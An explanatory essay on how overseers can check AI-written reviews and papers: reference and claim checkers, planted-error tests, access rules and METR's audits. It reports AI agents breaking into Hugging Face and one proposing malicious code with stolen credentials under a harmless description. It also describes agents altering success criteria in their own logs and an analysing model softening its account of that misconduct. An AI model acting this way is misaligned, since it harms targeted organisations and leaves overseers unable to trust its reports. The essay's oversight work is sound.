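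A human expert might get more from the paper than Gemini did, for instance by noticing an odd choice of dataset. But some faults can't be detected from a paper alone. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes another such system, gives the example of ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see how much it matters. If a system made up all of these experiments, an AI reviewer with only the text could not tell.

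Two projects from 2026 involved people, though neither set out to measure what reviewers gain from logs and code. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had an automated system produce 166 machine-learning papers and recruited volunteers, who wrote 282 reviews of 140 of them. The project kept the plans, code, logs and results behind every paper, including the failures. The volunteers, whose reviews included integrity checks, identified some strong papers but also recurring problems with narrow experiments, weak methods and research integrity.

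In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several praised AI reviewers for reading the code and finding that it didn't match the paper. One wrote that an AI reviewer had found a bias in the computation that "no other reviewer could have found from reading the manuscript alone". These are individual comments, so they don't show how often AI reviewers find such problems or raise false ones. But they suggest that human overseers could use code they have no time to read by having an AI system find discrepancies and a specialist check the relevant lines.

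### When the data or the logs are wrong too

An overseer who has the data can recalculate a paper's averages, look for copied patient records and check whether any patients are missing from the analysis. If they have the logs, they can also count the experiments left out of the paper. But data can be false too. One trial's authors told *Anaesthesia* that an uncredited medical student had made up the numbers. Carlisle had the spreadsheet from early on but didn't notice the repeated sequences until the paper's fourth revision. He could rarely tell whether an individual value was true, and relied on patterns that careless fabrication leaves behind. Someone using suitable software to fabricate data would presumably leave fewer of them.

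Logs have a similar weakness if the system under review writes them. Tang and colleagues point out that an agent which both runs experiments and reports on them can change the success criteria, or declare success on incomplete results, in ways that are hard to detect later. In FARS, a separate program therefore hands out the experiments one at a time and checks that the outputs are complete. This makes it harder to skip a step unnoticed, but doesn't ensure the step was done well. Luo and colleagues warn that their method may miss misconduct that never appears in the logs.

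Checking trial spreadsheets takes time and skill. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on the spreadsheet of the trial that his journal had published, and he sometimes found false data only on a second or third look. He had to compare the spreadsheets from three trials by the same authors side by side to discover that the trials shared some patients, with details such as age or weight altered. At three hours each, checking the spreadsheets behind a review of 60 trials would take 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks.

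An AI-written review also has two separate sets of records behind it: the logs of the system that wrote it and the data from the studies it cites. An overseer with complete logs from the velotrine review still couldn't find the patients missing from Osei's analysis, and could find them in Osei's spreadsheet only if the trial team had left those patients' rows in it.

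## Checking methods and rules of access

A committee with three working days to check a review of 60 trials can't read every paper, let alone open every spreadsheet. It has to choose among checks that differ in how much work they take and in what it can conclude if the review passes.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Look up each reference | The cited work exists and its details match | The work may not contain the claim |
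| Match quotes to the source | The words are in the document | The next paragraph may qualify them |
| Test whether a passage supports the claim | The claim follows from that passage | Other passages or papers may contradict it |
| Search for contrary or missing evidence | This search found nothing against the claim | A different search might |
| Repeat part of the work | A second attempt gave the same result | Both attempts may share a mistake |

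Ordinary software can do most of the checking in the top two rows. To match a quote, it ignores line breaks and hyphens and searches the document for the same string of characters. Some academic search tools already use code to confirm that their references exist. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references from such tools and found that the tools almost never invent one. The remaining problems were real papers cited for claims they don't support and small errors copied from the index.

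The other checks need judgement from a person or a language model. For instance, a reviewer could repeat part of the work by picking ten of the 60 trials at random, extracting the main result from each paper without looking at the review, and then comparing these results with the review's. This can miss errors that affect only a few results.

### Looking up references

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, describe a reference checker made of several AI agents.

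1. An extractor reads the PDF and splits each reference into title, authors, venue, year and identifier.
2. A memory agent compares the reference with ones the system has already verified. If the similarity is above 0.92 on a scale that ends at 1, the reference passes immediately.
3. Otherwise, a search agent retrieves the top Google results, and a judge (the model Gemini 3 Flash) compares them with the reference field by field.
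4. If that fails, another agent fetches the official record from Google Scholar, a publisher or a preprint archive, and the judge compares again. A reference that fails this comparison too counts as fake.

The shortcut in step 2 saves time, but might pass a reference that differs from a verified one by a single wrong author.

"Fake" here also covers a real paper cited with the wrong author. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) presents a rival checker that instead sorts references into real, potential and hallucinated, on the grounds that these call for different responses, such as correction or rejection.

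Shi and colleagues tested CiteAudit on 467 faulty references and 2,889 sound ones from real manuscripts. It flagged 444 of the faulty ones (95%) and 149 of the sound ones (5%). GPTZero's checker flagged 72% of the faulty references and 47% of the sound ones, though the company says it catches 99%. The comparison may be unfair to GPTZero, because Shi and colleagues were testing a competitor by their own definition of an error.

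They also built a larger test set by altering clean database entries, and argue that it represents real errors well because GPTZero caught 72% of the faulty references in both sets. But GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 sound references in the real set and none of the 3,586 in the artificial one. Published reference lists are messier than database entries, so a checker's false-alarm rate on clean entries is a poor guide to its rate on published lists.

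About one reference in seven in the real test set was faulty. The rate is far lower in published papers, and Zhao and colleagues put it at about one in 370 for PubMed Central in August 2025. At that rate, 37,000 references would include 100 fakes. If CiteAudit performed equally well on them, it would flag about 95 of the fakes and some 1,900 sound references, so only about one flag in 21 would be correct. A single review with 60 references would have about three false alarms, which a person can settle with a few searches.

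### DeepFact's verifier, step by step

DeepFact's verifier checks claims against the wider literature. Given the sentence "Velotrine prevents migraine attacks in adults (Harker 2021)", it would work as follows:

- It reads the whole review to see what the sentence means in context.
- It writes several different search queries, so that it might find Brandt's trial as well as Harker's.
- It retrieves documents through Google, and a language model summarises each one.
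- It asks follow-up questions about details the summaries may have dropped, such as whom Harker enrolled.
- It decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, and if its budget allows, it starts another round of searches. Otherwise it gives a verdict with its reasons.

Huang and colleagues compared it with other checkers on their test set of 621 claims. All the systems in the table used GPT-4.1.

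| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE, the best of four older fact-checking pipelines | 58.5% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact's verifier, ten related claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact's verifier, five related claims at a time | 77.9% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact's verifier, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |

Checking a 200-claim review would cost about $232 if claims were checked one at a time, or $42 if they were checked in groups of ten. Accuracy rose to 87.2% when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1.

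About 60% of the test claims were supported, so a program that passed every claim without reading it would have scored higher than all four older pipelines. Those pipelines look for short snippets and tend to reject a claim when they find none. One of them, SAFE, recognised only 40.6% of the supported claims. GPT-Researcher recognised 98.9% of them but, judging from its published scores, also passed about three quarters of the unsupported claims, because it accepted sources that were merely on the right topic. DeepFact's verifier recognised 88.2% of the supported claims and passed between a fifth and a quarter of the unsupported ones.

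The 83.4% score is not a fully independent check on the verifier. Specialists had revised the answer key over three rounds by auditing AI verdicts, and in two of those rounds the verdicts came from versions of this same verifier. If a specialist accepted a wrong verdict, the key now counts that mistake as correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune the test to a verifier's tendencies, and they plan a new expert audit whenever the updates exceed 5% of the verdicts.

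Huang and colleagues also tested the verifier on older collections of claims that it had no part in labelling. It agreed with the labels for 84.6% of the claims in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% of those in Factcheck-Bench. After re-examining the disagreements, they raised these figures to 94.7% and 93.0%. They re-examined only the disagreements, so any claim that the verifier and the original label both got wrong still counts as correct.

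### A second account of the same sources

If the verifier reports that Harker's paper supports the review, the overseer still hasn't seen the paper, only another AI system's account of it, which may itself rest on a summary. It isn't obvious why a second AI-written account should help if the first wasn't good enough to rely on.

Checking one system with another helps to the extent that the two make different mistakes. The DeepFact results allow a rough test of this for people and AI. In the first round, the specialists audited the verdicts of SmolAgents, a general research agent, rather than those of DeepFact's own verifier. Before that audit, the specialists were wrong on 39.2% of the test claims and SmolAgents on 27.3%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 10.7% of the claims (0.392 × 0.273). Both were in fact wrong on 11.2%, so their mistakes were almost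 unrelated. This is presumably one reason the first audit worked so well.

Two AI systems are likely to be more alike than that, but the evidence on how much is thin and mixed. When the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 versions of DeepFact's verifier audited each other's verdicts, the results were better than either version's alone, so they can't have shared all their mistakes. But when Huang and colleagues changed a label only if an AI auditor agreed with the specialist, accuracy hardly changed, rising from 86% to 88% in one round and falling from 90.9% to 90.2% in the next.

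A more worrying case began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had powered about 5% of the agents involved, to do most of the reading.

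In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators tried to spot-check it, but they found the records and the analysis hard to interpret and in practice had to defer to the model a good deal. They did catch some mistakes. One analysis missed a large amount of data, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets.

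The investigators also noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one incident, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The model's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the incident, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the code. This second opinion was further from the investigators' own view than the first.

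METR did not notice the model lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed. The investigators also say a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI. They didn't repeat the analysis with another company's model, so it's unclear how much of the slant came from using the same model as both subject and analyst.

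Using a checker from a different developer is therefore a sensible precaution, though unproven. Another is to show the overseer the evidence behind each verdict, preferably before the verdict, since people shown an AI's explanation were worse at catching its errors. Software should record where that evidence came from. Shi and colleagues found that general-purpose chatbots didn't reliably search for a reference when told to, and that users couldn't trace the evidence behind the answers.

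Planted errors give the overseer a measurement. Someone alters 20 sentences in a copy of the review and runs the checker on them. If it flags 15, its detection rate is about 75%, though with so few sentences the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 50% to 90%. The rate also allows an estimate of what remains:

> estimated genuine errors in total = genuine errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

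If the checker has found 12 genuine errors, the estimate is 12 ÷ 0.75 = 16, which leaves about four undiscovered.

Planting errors to measure how often a checker catches them works only if they are as hard to find as genuine errors. That is most doubtful for mistakes that the AI author and the checker share. If the author misread a passage in a way that language models tend to, a similar checker may misread it too, yet easily catch a number that a colleague changed by hand. The measured rate is then too high for the errors that matter most.

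### What reviewers have a right to see

Rule 1006 of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* addresses almost exactly this problem. Under the version in force since 1 December 2024, a court may accept a summary as evidence of what a large body of documents contains, if the documents are themselves admissible and nobody could conveniently examine them in court. The party offering the summary must make the originals or copies available to the other parties at a reasonable time and place, and the court can order it to bring them to court. The summary can count as evidence even if the documents are never admitted themselves. A different rule covers charts that only help a jury follow an argument.

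This gives the other side a right to examine the documents, and it usually has a strong reason to do so. A hospital committee reading the velotrine review has no opponent to check its sources. Access to the review's sources also wouldn't reveal Brandt's trial, which the review never used. A committee could still adopt the same basic condition and refuse to consider any synthesis whose author can't produce the sources on request.

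In medical evidence synthesis, the rules focus on the author. JBI reports that Cochrane and its partners published a joint position statement in four journals at once and endorsed the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) recommendations. RAISE gives separate advice to people who write syntheses, methodologists, the organisations involved and teams that develop AI tools. In Cochrane's version of the statement, Flemyng (2025) explains that developers need advice too because commercial interests often drive their tools, and many of the tools lack proper validation and come with little information about their limitations.

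New York Medical College's library notes in *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis* that authors must report their use of an AI tool and demonstrate that it won't compromise the rigour of the review. A good report on methods would help a reviewer decide where to look. But if an AI tool screened 3,000 abstracts, a reviewer would need the abstracts, or at least the list of rejected ones, to discover that it had wrongly discarded a trial.

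arXiv relies on penalties. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check an AI model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who explained the policy, said that such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper", Research Information reports. His examples include invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to make further changes. After the ban, authors would have to get each paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it.

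By July the policy sounded somewhat milder. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and that arXiv will require peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, "in a number of cases". All co-authors normally share responsibility, but arXiv wouldn't suspend a collaboration of thousands because of one member. It finds suspect papers through a detection program and readers' complaints. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

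arXiv's examples are all errors that show in the text or in an index search. A real paper cited for something it doesn't say would rarely be incontrovertible evidence of anything, because people make that mistake without AI. The ban may therefore clean up reference lists and do little for citation support.

Journals and conferences vary widely in how they check submissions. NeurIPS told its reviewers to report hallucinated references, which they could detect with the manuscript and a search engine. *Anaesthesia* asked authors for the patient data itself, which reviewers couldn't have found on their own.

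### When the sources can't be shared

An author may be unable or unwilling to hand over patient files, unpublished trial reports or companies' internal records. A reviewer can instead read the material in a secure data room without taking it away, or one trusted reviewer can get full access and tell everyone else what they found. The owner of the material can also publish a statement of what it withheld. METR's work with AI developers has combined all three methods.

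The Hugging Face investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. They received the agents' records, more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and answers from nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data.

The investigators got many more records by asking for them. For the first two visits they had only about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit they received 1,196, which OpenAI had selected with a much simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. To test for omissions, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and checked whether their records included the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant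 activity on the board, although many of the records were missing small parts. The same test would work for a literature review, with an independent list of trials in place of the messages.

Working in someone else's building limited what the investigators could do. They couldn't confirm one detail because they had added it to their account after leaving, and they couldn't repeat some earlier experiments on the fuller data.

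OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether it had removed anything important. They wrote that it hadn't, except where the text notes a removal. OpenAI also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had over a hundred. The investigators paraphrased the rest in curly brackets, so readers can at least tell which words are original.

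METR has also reviewed risk reports, in which the developer Anthropic argues that its models pose little danger of certain kinds. For an early review, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to questions, and interviewed key staff. The documents included an unredacted copy of the report and a critical draft by one of Anthropic's own teams. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also covers the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. Anthropic revised that report during the process, so METR (2026) published a separate review of each version to let readers see which text the criticism applies to.

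One of these reviews found the kind of error this access is meant to expose. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of a model and summarised the answers in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026), which had seen non-public material, found that the summary counted a missing answer as a "no". A reader with only the summary presumably could not have noticed this. METR also judged the survey too small and too coarse to support much of a conclusion, but it agreed that the risk was very low because of other, later evidence. An overseer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would therefore have missed a serious fault in the report.

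For everyone else, the trusted reviewer's account is secondary evidence, and its value depends on the reviewer's independence. METR discloses the pressures on its own. It took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the investigation, and it says that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of its drafting. Access is also voluntary. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier work. But Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust with the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's August report had not done so.

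### A plan for 200 claims and 24 hours

The following plan uses assumed numbers for illustration. A hospital has one reviewer for three eight-hour days to check the velotrine review, which has 200 claims and 60 references. The review's conclusion depends on 40 of those claims.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Look up all the references by software and settle the flags by hand | 1 |
| Read the review and mark the 40 essential claims | 2 |
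| Plant 20 errors in a copy and run an AI verifier on those and on all 200 claims | 2 |
| Audit the essential claims that the verifier flags (about six, at 14 minutes each) | 1.5 |
| Search for relevant trials without using the review, then compare the lists | 5 |
| Check 24 of the other essential claims from scratch (25 minutes each) | 10 |
| Request patient data for the most influential trial, and write down what nobody has checked | 2.5 |

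The verifier costs about $255 at DeepFact's price. It will also flag about 20 less important claims, which the reviewer can send back to the review's author. The times per claim come from the generous estimates for DeepFact's specialists. If checking a claim from scratch took two hours, the reviewer could check only five in the ten hours.

Now suppose that one of the 40 essential claims is wrong and would change the decision. Assume that the verifier flags 75% of wrong claims and 12% of correct ones, and that the reviewer accepts 92% of its correct flags and recognises 60% of errors when checking from scratch. The reviewer then has a 69% chance (0.75 × 0.92) of catching the error through a flag. If the verifier misses the error, it is among about 35 unflagged claims. The reviewer checks 24 of these, which adds another 10 percentage points to the chance of catching it.

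With the verifier, the reviewer spends 13.5 hours planting errors, auditing flags and checking claims. Without it, the reviewer could use that time to check 32 of the 40 essential claims. The table compares the two approaches.

| Situation | Chance of finding the error with the verifier | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the author's | 79% | 48% |
| The verifier shares the author's mistake | 41% | 48% |

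On these assumptions, the verifier is worth using unless it shares more than about 80% of the author's decisive mistakes. Nobody has measured that percentage for current research agents, and it can't be measured with the planted errors, so the plan reserves ten hours for claims that the verifier has passed. If the same model wrote and checked the review, a cautious committee would use another developer's model to check it or give those claims more time.

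None of these percentages covers Brandt's trial, which is missing from the review, or the patients missing from Osei's analysis. The five-hour search has a fair chance of finding Brandt's trial, which was larger than any in the review. The committee will learn about Osei's missing patients only if the trial team sends its data, and may have to decide before that happens.
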